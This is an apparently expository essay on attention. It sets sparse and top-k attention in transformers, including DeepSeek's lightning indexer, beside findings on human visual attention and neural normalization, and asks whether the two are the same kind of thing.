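The function sets the threshold τ so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. For the original scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1 and the first item gets all the weight.

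Sparsemax gives all the weight to one item whenever that item leads every other by at least 1, however many others there are. The item that leads by 5 would therefore keep a weight of 1 among 10,000 items. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves a similar result for α-entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax. If a fixed number of items lead the rest by a large enough margin, they keep all the weight however long the input is.

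Sparsemax also works with ordinary gradient descent. Its weights change continuously, with a kink but no jump when an item reaches zero. In the example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, raising the first score by 0.1 changes them to 0.80 and 0.20. A small change to the third score changes none of the weights, so that item receives no gradient through its score. Martins and Astudillo found that sparsemax performed about as well as softmax at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while giving weight to fewer words.

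Top-k selection is a simpler rule that applies softmax to only the k highest scores. In the worked example, setting k = 2 has the same effect as masking the third item. Unlike sparsemax, top-k can change the output abruptly, because an item that moves into the top k may immediately receive substantial weight.

Top-k also limits dispersion. If 2,048 items remain after selection, the item that leads by 5 gets a weight of about 0.07, whether the text has ten thousand tokens or a million. But neither rule saves much computation if the network must first calculate every ordinary score. Saving more requires a way to decide what to keep that takes less computation.

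### How DeepSeek's sparse attention works

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes such a method. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small network called the lightning indexer to each attention layer. To update token t, the layer goes through three steps:

1. The indexer gives every earlier token s an index score:

 I_ts = the sum of w_tj ReLU(q_tj · k_s) over all indexer heads j

The queries q_tj and the coefficients w_tj come from token t, and the key k_s comes from token s. These queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention. If two heads have dot products of 3 and −2 and coefficients of 0.5 and 1, the index score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5, because negative dot products are replaced with 0. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and the main attention heads apply the usual formula, including softmax, to those tokens only.

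At the end of a 128,000-token text, the main attention uses 1.6 per cent of the tokens. Its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes much less computation because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit numbers.

Gradients can't pass through top-k selection, so the indexer can't learn from the model's prediction errors. DeepSeek avoids reinforcement learning here by training the indexer to imitate full attention. The team started from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and trained in two stages.

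In the first stage, the model kept using full attention, and only the indexer's parameters changed. For each token, the team added up the attention weights from all the main heads and rescaled them to sum to one. The indexer learned to make the softmax of its index scores match this target. The stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

In the second stage, the team switched on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The main model learned from prediction errors, while the indexer still learned only by imitation. The indexer's target now covered only the selected tokens, so leaving out a useful token did not directly increase its loss.

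The sparse model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard tests and on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from different models. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. This is good evidence that selection did little harm on these tasks, though the extra training may have hidden a small loss. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) reports that the method cut the cost of training and running the model on long texts by more than half.

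### Open models in 2026

Ding lists six developers of open models that have adopted top-k selection:

| Developer | First model with selection | Date | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Tokens |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | February 2026 | Tokens |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 2026 | Blocks of tokens |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Blocks of four tokens |
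| Tencent | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 | Tokens |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Tokens, in some layers |

*DeepSeek-V4* combines selection with compression. Some layers blend the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries, select some of those entries, and blend the selected ones with softmax. Other layers compress more heavily and read every entry. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. In the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 read a record compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). With a context of one million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and a tenth of the memory for keys and values.

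With inputs this long, even a lightweight indexer requires a lot of computation. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that an indexer in every layer repeats its pass over the whole text, and proposes letting some layers reuse another layer's selection. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that does this and also narrows the search. In the second half of the network, one layer scores all the entries and builds a pool of candidates, for example 16,384, from which later indexers choose their 512 entries. With these and other changes, lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The model used sparse attention from the start of training, with no full-attention stage.

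Some layers in leading models neither select tokens nor use softmax. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) describe Kimi K3, the top open model in August, as a hybrid that includes Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that this operation stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, much like a recurrent network. For each new token, it looks up the value that the state associates with the token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes in the difference. Older information gradually decays. Such a layer can lose details of any token through compression, whereas top-k keeps some tokens intact and ignores the rest.

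### What a selector can miss

Researchers often test fast selectors by their recall, which *AttentionIndex* (2026) defines as the share of the indexer's full top k that a faster selector also finds. A selector with perfect recall can still miss a token that full attention would have weighted heavily, because the indexer may have given that token a low score.

Ding proves that selection can also make a problem harder, even when the selector may use any rule that scores tokens in pairs. The input is a long table of random bits followed by several blocks of bits. Each block gives one digit of an address, depending on whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the answer is the table entry at that address. Full attention can solve this in two layers, one to work out the address and one to look up the entry. A two-layer sparse transformer that keeps too few tokens does barely better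 than guessing, even when information from every token could reach the output.

The proof gives little support to Ding's suggestion that this limitation may help explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones, from a lag of about three months in October 2025 to about six in late 2026. Ding shows that a sparse transformer with L layers can solve the problem when k^(L−1) is larger than the table. If each layer keeps 2,048 tokens, three layers are enough for a table of four million bits, and real models have dozens of layers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* had already described a widening gap in 2025, when most open models still used full attention, and listed the inefficiency of full attention among the causes.

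Sparse attention still differs in kind from a very sharp softmax. Softmax attention computes a score for every token with the main queries and keys, and a gradient can in principle raise even a very small weight again. When a selector drops a token, the main attention doesn't process it and gets no information about it. DeepSeek's original design is less drastic than a glimpse network because its indexer uses a little computation on every token before choosing which to keep. In this respect it is closer to AdaptiveNN, which processes the whole scene at low resolution before choosing which regions to process in detail.

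## Selective attention in human vision

People also take in a whole scene coarsely while they examine parts of it in detail. The eye's jumps are called saccades, and the part of the retina that sees sharply is called the fovea. Attention is overt when people choose a place by moving their eyes, and covert when they favour a place or a thing while their eyes stay still, as when they look at the person talking to them but keep track of the door.

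An eye movement changes the image on the retina, so a person may see better afterwards only because the image is sharper. Lindsay points out that when the eyes stay still, the image can be identical with and without attention. Any difference in performance must then come from how the brain processes the image.

### Attending to a place with the eyes still

In *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980) isolated covert spatial attention with a cueing task. Twelve volunteers looked at the centre of a screen and pressed a key as soon as a target letter appeared 7 degrees to the left or right. About a second earlier they saw either an arrow, which pointed to the correct side 80 per cent of the time, or a plus sign, which meant both sides were equally likely. On half the trials they also saw a letter, which matched the target 80 per cent of the time. About a quarter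 of the trials had no target, to discourage people from pressing too early.

The table shows the average response times.

| What the cue predicted | Correct cue | No information | Wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the letter would appear | 249 ms | 266 ms | 297 ms |
| Which letter would appear | 267 ms | 274 ms | 270 ms |

An arrow pointing to where a signal would appear sped up responses by 17 milliseconds, and an arrow pointing to the wrong place slowed them by 31 milliseconds. Knowing which letter to expect made hardly any difference. Posner and colleagues argue that both kinds of cue should have helped if people were simply using any information they could get. This finding applies to detecting a clear signal on an empty screen. In a cluttered picture, knowing the letter's shape would probably help too.

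Eye movements can't explain the result. In an earlier version of the task, the researchers tracked people's eyes and found movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4 per cent of trials, and these trials didn't change the outcome. People also weren't just guessing more readily at the expected place. When 14 volunteers had to decide whether the target was a letter or a digit, they were faster at the expected place but made no more errors there.

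Keeping attention on one place seems to take effort. When the likely place stayed the same for a whole block of trials and no cue announced it, people no longer responded faster there, although they still responded more slowly at unexpected places. People were also poor at attending to two separate places. In one set of experiments, four lights stood in a row, and volunteers knew which was most likely to come on and which was second most likely. In two repeats of this experiment, people responded to the second most likely light 16 milliseconds faster than to the least likely ones if it was next to the most likely light, but only 5 milliseconds faster if it was further away. Posner and colleagues compare attention to a spotlight, which can widen but can't easily split in two.

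### Goals and sudden flashes

An arrow in the middle of the screen directs attention top-down, because it has no effect unless the viewer interprets it. A flash at the edge of vision attracts attention bottom-up. Muller and Rabbitt (1989) compared the two by showing either a central arrow or a brief brightening of one of four boxes away from the centre. The two kinds of cue helped and hindered viewers over different time courses. According to Lindsay, a flash affects covert attention for about 80 to 130 milliseconds after it appears. It can help the viewer if the target appears in the same place and hinder them if it appears elsewhere.

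The distinction is less clear outside such experiments. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, note that goal-driven attention is sometimes quite automatic, while how strongly a stimulus attracts attention often depends on what the person is trying to do. People also attend more to things that have brought them rewards before. Some researchers therefore add a third source of attention, selection history, but Hommel and colleagues object that past experience shapes both goals and what counts as conspicuous, so it isn't a separate source.

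### Searching for a colour or a shape

Feature-based attention favours a property, such as red, wherever it appears. Visual search depends on it, since a person looking for a red coat knows its colour but not its location.

In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) measured how much search slows down as the number of items increases. Six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one of two keys to report whether the target was there. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, the target was a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts. In the other, it was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it.

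| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Blue letter or S | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |

A blue letter or an S seems to pop out, however many other letters there are. The green T doesn't, and the search times fit a search that checks one letter after another. In such a search, people check about half of the letters on average before finding the target, but they have to check all of them to be sure that it is absent. The extra time per letter should therefore be half as large when the target is present, and the measured ratio was 0.43. Two volunteers who practised for 13 blocks (1,664 trials) still searched for the green T this way.

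Treisman and Gelade conclude that the visual system registers colours and shapes in parallel across the whole scene, but needs attention to join them into objects. Without attention, features can combine wrongly, producing errors called illusory conjunctions. For example, a person who glances at a green X and a brown T may report a green T.

Later work has weakened the idea that people search strictly one item at a time. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (2022) cites studies in which the two-to-one ratio was unreliable, especially in small displays, and others that question whether people check everything before deciding the target is absent. It also describes an influential alternative, Wolfe's Guided Search. In this model, a first stage analyses all the items in parallel and gives each a priority, based partly on its similarity to the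 target. Attention then goes from item to item in order of priority, as in the search for the red coat.

Rosenholtz (2024) argues in *Visual Attention in Crisis* that some traditional methods may have measured the limits of peripheral vision rather than those of attention. Away from the fovea, nearby shapes and colours interfere with each other, so a green T surrounded by brown Ts and green Xs could be hard to find for that reason alone. Treisman and Gelade kept the average distance from the fovea constant, but displays with more letters were also more crowded because the area stayed the same, so their experiment can't rule out this explanation.

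People also shift covert attention and move their eyes during visual search, so search doesn't test feature-based attention alone. Lindsay cites a cleaner test, in which people who attended to stripes at a particular angle became better at detecting faint stripes at that angle than at any other.

### Does attention spread through objects?

Object-based attention favours a whole object, including parts irrelevant to the task. The standard test comes from *Shifting visual attention between objects and locations* (Egly, Driver and Rafal, 1994). Two outlined rectangles lie side by side, and one end of one rectangle brightens briefly. The target appears at that end 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it appears at the far end of the same rectangle or the near end of the other one, which are equally far from the cue. If attention depended only on distance, responses at these two places should be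 equally fast.

A wrong cue slowed people by 40 milliseconds, and by a further 13 milliseconds when the target was in the other rectangle, according to *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?* (Pilz, Roggeveen and colleagues, 2012). Egly and colleagues also tested people with damage to either the left or the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Both groups had more trouble shifting attention to targets on the side opposite the damage. The extra delay from switching between objects was larger on that side only in people with left-sided damage, which suggests that shifts between places and shifts between objects depend on partly different processes.

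The object effect is much less reliable than the spatial one. Pilz and colleagues asked 120 people to identify a letter in a version of the task. People were 29.2 milliseconds faster within the cued object than outside it when the rectangles were horizontal, but 16.3 milliseconds slower when they were vertical. This pattern would arise if attention moves more easily from side to side than up and down, because a horizontal shift stays inside a horizontal rectangle but crosses between vertical ones. Averaging the two orientations cancels that advantage and leaves an object effect of 6.5 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 60 people only had to detect the target, as in the original task, and the average effect was 9 milliseconds, which was significant.

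Publication practices may have made the effect look stronger. Francis and Thunell (2022), in *Excess success in articles on object-based attention*, point out that most studies tested only 10 to 20 people, too few to detect such a small difference every time, yet almost none reported a failure. For one article whose eight experiments all supported its conclusions, they estimated about a 6 per cent chance that all eight would succeed again if repeated, even if the effects were as large as reported.

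Rosenholtz suggests that the edges between the two rectangles may simply make the target harder to see. Grignolio, Meyyappan and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Object Prioritization in Vision*, avoided this problem by measuring attention before any target appeared. Thirty people heard a number that indicated one corner of the screen while electrodes recorded their alpha waves, which weaken on the side of the brain opposite the attended place. A vertical rectangle lies entirely in the left or right half of the visual field, but a horizontal one crosses both. If attention spreads through the cued rectangle, the difference in alpha waves between the two sides of the brain should be larger for vertical rectangles, and it was. This is good evidence that objects influence attention, although the effect on response times is probably small.

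### Missing a gorilla

Cueing experiments measure how many milliseconds misplaced attention adds to a response, but people can also miss an event completely, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 people a video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted the passes made by one team. Partway through, either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the players for about five seconds. Across all versions, 46 per cent of viewers did not report the event when asked about it straight afterwards.

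The viewers' task strongly affected whether they noticed the event. Of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, 45 per cent noticed it, compared with 64 per cent of those who kept a single count. The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of people watching the black team noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those watching the white team.

Rosenholtz suggests that such failures may reflect a limit on how complex a task a person can carry out, and the effect of the harder count fits this well. The effect of shirt colour is harder to explain this way, because both groups had the same task. It looks more like feature-based attention, which favours things that share the target's colour and disregards those that don't. It seems unlikely that viewers saw the gorilla and immediately forgot it, given how strange it was.

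### What attention does to neurons

Moran and Desimone (1985) found that attention changes how single neurons respond in macaque monkeys. They put two stimuli inside the receptive field of one V4 neuron, for example a red bar that made it fire strongly and a green bar that had little effect. The monkey had to attend to one and ignore the other. The neuron responded strongly when the monkey attended to the red bar, but its response dropped sharply when the monkey attended to the green bar, even though the red bar was still there. The neuron responded as if its receptive field had shrunk to fit the attended bar. If the ignored bar was outside the receptive field, switching attention had no clear effect on the responses of V4 neurons.

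Later studies also found effects with a single stimulus. Lindsay gives the typical increase in firing rate as 20 to 30 per cent, with larger changes in later visual areas. Attention also makes responses more consistent from one trial to the next and reduces the random variation that neighbouring neurons share. The brain can average out variation that is independent in each neuron but not variation that neurons share, so reducing the shared variation can improve the signal even if no neuron fires faster.

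Feature-based attention acts across the whole visual field. Treue and Martínez-Trujillo (1999) recorded from motion-sensitive neurons while monkeys attended to moving dots on the opposite side of the screen from the area those neurons respond to. The neurons responded more strongly when the attended dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction. Using human brain scans, Saenz and colleagues (2002) similarly found that attending to one direction of motion strengthened the response to the same motion in a part of the screen that people were ignoring. This effect helps with search. When someone looks for a red coat in a station, it can mark every red thing as a candidate before they know where the coat is.

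Recordings alone can't show what causes these changes. Moore and Fallah (2001) therefore stimulated the frontal eye field of monkeys, a brain area that helps control saccades, with currents too weak to move the eyes. The monkeys became better at noticing a slight dimming of a target, but only if the target was where a stronger current would have sent their gaze. Moore and Armstrong (2003) found that such stimulation also increased the responses of V4 neurons whose receptive fields covered that location.

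Posner and colleagues had concluded that shifts of attention are not closely related to the system that moves the eyes. The stimulation results make a complete separation unlikely, as does the finding, which Hommel and colleagues review, that people see fine differences better where their eyes are about to land.

### Biased competition

Desimone and Duncan (1995) explained many of these results with the theory of biased competition. Objects in a scene compete to control the responses of neurons, and attention biases the competition towards one of them. The bias may come from a goal, such as finding red things, or from the stimulus itself, such as a flash. An object that wins in one brain area tends to win in others, so areas that handle colour, shape and position come to process the same object.

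Take a V4 neuron that fires 40 times a second for the red bar alone and 10 times for the green bar alone. Its response to both can be written as a weighted average:

response = w × 40 + (1 − w) × 10

Without attention, w is about one half and the neuron fires 25 times a second. If attention to the red bar raises w to two thirds, the rate rises to 30, and if attention to the green bar lowers w to one third, the rate falls to 20. Attention can therefore reduce a neuron's firing rate, which a theory of simple amplification would not predict.

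### The normalization model

Biased competition doesn't specify how the brain sets w. Reynolds and Heeger (2009) proposed a calculation based on divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours:

response = A × E / (σ + the sum of A × E over the pool)

E is the excitation a neuron receives from the stimulus, and A is the gain from attention, which is 1 without attention and larger with it. The constant σ prevents division by zero and determines how quickly the response levels off as the stimulus gets stronger. The pool includes the neuron itself and neurons with a wide range of preferred places and features.

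Suppose two equal stimuli each excite their own neuron with E = 10, and σ = 1. Without attention, each neuron responds at 10 / (1 + 10 + 10) = 0.476. If attention doubles the gain for the first stimulus, its neuron responds at 20 / (1 + 20 + 10) = 0.645 and the other at 10 / 31 = 0.323.

| Display | First neuron, A = 1 | First neuron, A = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stimuli | 0.476 | 0.645 | +35% |
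| First stimulus alone | 0.909 | 0.952 | +5% |

The same doubling has a much larger effect when stimuli compete. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, use a related model to explain why attention has stronger effects when a receptive field contains more than one stimulus. In their model, attention works only through normalization.

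The formula also gives the weighted average for the V4 neuron. Both bars now excite the neuron, and they contribute equally to the pool because it contains neurons with varied preferences. If σ is small enough to ignore, doubling the gain for the red bar gives a rate of (2 × 40 + 1 × 10) / (2 + 1) = 30, the same as the weighted average with w = 2/3.

Some experiments found that attention multiplies a neuron's response, while others found that it acts as if the stimulus had higher contrast, which helps with faint stimuli but not with strong ones. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* credits normalization models with reconciling many of these results. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, the outcome depends on how large the attended area is compared with the stimulus. Suppose that a large pattern excites ten neurons in the same pool with E = 10 each:

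- Without attention, each responds at 10 / 101 = 0.099.
- If attention doubles the gain of all ten, each responds at 20 / 201, still about 0.100, because the pool grows as well.
- If attention doubles the gain of only one, it responds at 20 / 111 = 0.180, an increase of 82 per cent.

For a faint pattern with E = 0.1, doubling the gain of all ten neurons raises each response by a third, from 0.050 to 0.067. Wide attention therefore acts like higher contrast, while narrow attention acts more like multiplying the response.

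The model explains a lot with few parts, but its flexibility makes it harder to refute. *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* (2016) notes that only a few studies had tested such models directly on single neurons with varied arrangements of stimuli. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* (2026) extends the model beyond vision and reproduces changes in auditory neurons, but the fit allows the attention and suppression fields to move and the suppression field to widen.

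### Does attention filter or amplify?

Early theories often described attention as a filter that blocks irrelevant signals, and Moran and Desimone's result seems to fit that description. Increases in firing rate suggest an amplifier instead. In the normalization model, amplification can produce filtering. In the worked example, the response to the second stimulus fell from 0.476 to 0.323 even though attention left its gain unchanged, because the first stimulus added more to the shared pool.

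With A = 100 for the first stimulus, the responses would be 0.989 and 0.010. The second response is close to zero but never reaches it, much as with softmax. A weaker response to an ignored stimulus therefore does not by itself show that the brain has a separate mechanism for blocking it, though it may have one. *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal across human sensory and motor brain maps?* notes that Reynolds and Heeger left explicit suppression out of their attention field but said it could be added if the evidence required it.

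### Is limited capacity the reason for attention?

In his October 2026 review, Woodman treats limited capacity as the reason attention exists. Hommel and colleagues think this explanation risks being circular, because some researchers use "attention" to mean the limit itself and others use it to mean the way of coping with that limit.

Selection may instead have originated in the control of movement. An animal fleeing from two predators can take the average of its two escape routes and still get away. But an animal approaching two pieces of food has to choose one, even if its brain could process both perfectly, because the average direction leads between them. Lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours about 550 million years ago, already have separate circuits for escape and approach. These circuits are in the tectum, which corresponds to the human superior colliculus, a structure that helps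 control both gaze and covert attention.

This is a convincing argument that limited capacity is not the only reason to select, but it doesn't easily explain Posner's results. His volunteers pressed the same key wherever the letter appeared, so they didn't have to choose between actions, yet a wrong cue still slowed them down.

The limit is also difficult to measure. *Keeping it real* (2021) points out that the result depends on the task. People can track only about four moving objects, but their capacity seems almost unlimited when a target differs from everything else by one feature. Rosenholtz's earlier *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) says that theories of selective attention explain the failures of vision better than its successes, such as grasping what a scene is about at a glance. She attributes many of the failures to the loss of detail in peripheral vision and to limits on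 how complex a decision people can make.

Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025) reply in *In defense of attention* that decision limits cannot replace selection during perception, and that attention is still needed to explain both limited perceptual processing and what people experience. The two sides agree that performance has limits, but disagree about whether those limits come from a resource that attention distributes or from how the visual system represents a scene.

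### Is there one thing called attention?

Hommel and colleagues argue that the word "attention" covers too many abilities to name a single process. Their list includes ignoring distractions, joining features into objects, searching, doing two tasks at once and staying alert. *Attention*, a 2022 taxonomy, sorts kinds of attention along seven dimensions, including what a person attends to, whether they chose to, and for how long.

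Hommel and colleagues also argue that the boundary between attention and other functions is unclear. The responses of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex depend on both where an animal is attending and which movement it is planning. Researchers have debated for decades whether this area controls attention or intention, but Hommel and colleagues think the distinction is false. They recommend dropping "attention" as the name of a specific system and studying the separate processes that select information for action.

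Rosenholtz's article renewed the debate, and 30 commentaries on it appeared in November 2025. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) rejects the idea of a crisis and argues that attention has worked well as a loose concept and that insisting on one definition can mislead researchers. Woodman still uses the term, but writes of attention "mechanisms" in the plural and says that researchers poorly understand the brain's limited capacity.

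The normalization model succeeds with one formula for attention to both places and features, but that doesn't show that attention is a single mechanism. The brain also normalizes responses when attention plays no part, for example when it adjusts to a brighter or busier scene, and similar calculations occur in many species and senses. The formula therefore describes a general process that attention uses. It doesn't specify what sets A, which seems to depend on goals, sudden events, past rewards and planned movements. The evidence favours Hommel and colleagues on whether there is a single mechanism, although researchers can accept this and still use "attention" as a name for the family of effects.

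## Is transformer attention the same kind of thing as human attention?

If human attention is a family of effects with no single mechanism, a transformer's operation doesn't have to copy a particular brain circuit to count as attention. But it should share some of the features that lead psychologists to group those effects together, and several critics think it doesn't. The statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the name "at best a joke" in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano writes in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* (The Transmitter, 2025) that most cognitive neuroscientists wouldn't consider transformer attention to be attention.

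Their objections, together with those of other researchers, make up an argument with four premises:

1. Human attention serves a current goal, while self-attention only compares items with one another.
2. Human attention manages scarce capacity, while full self-attention processes everything.
3. Attention in the brain mainly changes the strength of a signal where it is, while a transformer moves content from one position to another.
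4. Human attention unfolds in time through recurrent circuits, while a transformer layer does its work in a single pass.

One difference alone would prove little, because some human attention also lacks one of these features. For example, a sudden flash attracts attention regardless of the person's goal.

### Does self-attention serve a goal?

Everyone agrees that attention is selective, but not all selection is attention. Wayne Wu's 2024 encyclopedia entry *Attention* gives the example of light-sensitive cells in the retina, which select certain wavelengths. Wu describes attention as selection that guides behaviour. In most experiments, the instructions determine what people select. Volunteers told to find a red E, for example, select letters to decide whether each is the target.

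An operation therefore isn't attention just because its softmax favours some items. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, count softmax as a similarity with human attention, since giving one item more weight leaves less for the rest. But they argue that a transformer lacks top-down control, because its attention weights come entirely from training and the input data. Shalizi similarly objects that what a person attends to depends on the person's current state, whereas attention weights depend only on how similar the query is to each key.

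This objection leaves out the prompt, which is part of the input. Suppose you give a language model a description of the station and ask, "What colour is the coat?" If the question comes first, every token of the description can attend to it. If the question comes last, the mask stops it from changing the description's vectors, but the queries from the question and the answer can still pick out the coat's colour. Either way, the instruction affects the attention weights.

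In the three-item example, changing the query moved the largest weight from item 1 to item 3, although the keys and parameters stayed the same. An instruction that changes the query can therefore change which item a head favours. After the first layer, each query is computed from a vector that already contains information from other tokens, so "similarity" depends on the network's current state. This is close to what Shalizi says is missing.

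The role of the task is even clearer in cross-attention. In the translation system of Bahdanau and colleagues, the attention weights depended on what the network had to write next. If the queries came from the words "red coat" and the keys from patches of a photograph, the queries would work much like a searcher's template of the target. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* also introduces attention models by describing the cues that guide human visual attention.

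Transformers lack the separate system that people have for choosing and maintaining goals. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that people direct their attention deliberately, in line with their beliefs and intentions. *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023), a PhD thesis, nevertheless likens self-attention to the central executive, the system that controls attention in some psychological theories. This comparison goes too far, because Lindsay describes attention as the output of executive control, and an attention head similarly applies whatever goal its query contains without choosing between goals.

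Bottom-up attention could be a better match because it needs no goal. *From generative AI to the brain* suggests bottom-up attention could be a variant of self-attention with a smaller dynamic range, because the brain's way of detecting conspicuous things changes only slowly in adults. Both compare items with their surroundings, but a red coat is conspicuous because it differs from the grey coats around it, whereas a dot product is largest when two vectors match. A head could learn matrices that reverse this, but nothing in the formula makes it favour unusual items.

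The premise is true of a vision transformer that only classifies photographs, because its task never changes and nothing in the input specifies it. But it is false of a language model that follows instructions.

### Is there a scarce resource?

In *For both consciousness and AI, attention is all you need*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano explains attention as a way to save energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy. Graziano says that the visual system focuses on less than one in a million details at any moment, and that without this selection the same intelligence would need a brain the size of a house.

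Full self-attention doesn't save processing in this way, because it compares every pair of items. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a way to extract relationships from the context, not a solution to a processing limit. A 2022 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems*, addressed the question of why attention has proved useful in these systems even though they don't necessarily share the mind's limits.

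An attention head's output has a fixed size, which is part of the answer. Lindsay explains that translation networks without attention had to compress every sentence, however long, into one vector. With attention, they could keep a vector for each input word and compute a new summary for each word they produced. The summary is still a bottleneck, but its contents can change with each output word.

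For an image of 1,024 patches, an attention head with 64-entry value vectors combines 65,536 numbers into 64 for each query, so it cannot pass on everything. The attention weights also add up to one, so putting more weight on the patches that show a coat leaves less for those that show a clock.

Every patch has its own query. The head produces 1,024 outputs of 64 numbers each, or 65,536 numbers in total, so its output is as large as its set of input values. One patch's query can favour the coat without reducing how much another's favours the clock. In people, however, attending to one place takes attention away from others. In the cueing experiments of Posner and colleagues, an arrow that sped up responses on one side slowed them on the other.

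The bottleneck matters more when a single vector determines the output. A language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so that vector must contain everything the prediction needs. The model may have processed the whole text, but most of the detail can't fit in this vector.

Lindsay's definition of attention as the control of limited resources fits sparse attention much better than full self-attention. When the text is very long, computation becomes scarce, and an indexer selects which tokens the main attention processes. So the premise that transformer attention has no limited resource to control is right about full self-attention, apart from the limited size of each output, but not about every transformer. That premise also matters less if Hommel and colleagues are right that animals would need to select what to act on even with unlimited processing capacity.

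### Gain and mixing

Attention typically raises a visual neuron's firing rate by 20 to 30 per cent, so a gain of 1.25 can represent its effect in a simple comparison. The comparison assumes that the three values from the worked example are also the vectors at three positions in an image, and that the query (1, 0, 1, 0) belongs to position 2. The table omits the updates that the other positions would receive at the same time, and assumes that the output matrix changes nothing.

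| Operation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Gain of 1.25 at position 1 | (12.5, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Transformer attention at position 2 | (10, 0) | (7.55, 13.35) | (10, 10) |

Gain strengthens the signal at position 1, but the signal stays there and its second entry is still zero. The transformer instead adds the blend (7.55, 3.35) to the vector at position 2. If the first entry stands for red, the vector at position 2 now represents red, although nothing red is there.

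Transformer attention often serves to move features from one position to another. For example, *Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the vector for "it" takes in content from "the animal", which gives the network information about what the pronoun refers to. In human vision, moving features this way would resemble an illusory conjunction, the kind of error that Treisman and Gelade thought attention prevents.

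The contrast is less sharp than the table suggests, because the head multiplies each value by its attention weight, which is a kind of gain, before adding up the results. Lindsay compares soft attention in image networks to covert spatial attention because both multiply the activity at a location while the input stays the same. By this comparison, transformer attention differs from covert spatial attention only in the addition step.

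Neurons also add up inputs. In the earlier V4 example, doubling the gain for the red bar changed the weights in the average of the two bars' responses from one half each to two thirds and one third. Softmax gives the same two weights when one score is 0.69 higher than the other, because the exponential of 0.69 is about 2. Gain at one stage can therefore look like mixing at the next. But a V4 neuron can only mix signals from its own receptive field, whereas a head can receive a whole vector from the other end of a text.

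A transformer can also imitate gain. Suppose that a head divides its weight between the current token and a sink whose value is zero. If the token gets a weight of a, and the value and output matrices together multiply its vector x by 0.25, the update produces

x + 0.25ax = (1 + 0.25a)x

This is a gain between 1 and 1.25, depending on a. Self-attention can therefore apply gain, though the formula doesn't favour this over moving content.

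In some theories, the brain moves content too. Lindsay describes Heinke and Humphreys' Selective Attention for Identification Model, in which attention routes information from one part of the retina to a separate representation called the focus of attention. A coat on the left and a coat on the right can therefore end up in the same place for recognition. A transformer head that puts nearly all its weight on one patch does something very similar when it copies that patch's value to another position.

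Some neural evidence suggests that attention affects communication between brain areas as well as signal strength. Lindsay reports that attention increases synchrony between neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and neurons in V4 when they represent the attended stimulus. Synchronised neurons have more influence on the areas that receive their signals. This supports the general idea of routing, but it doesn't show that the brain copies content as freely as a transformer does. The model also has one focus of attention, whereas a layer of ViT-Base has 12 heads that each route information to all 197 of its vectors.

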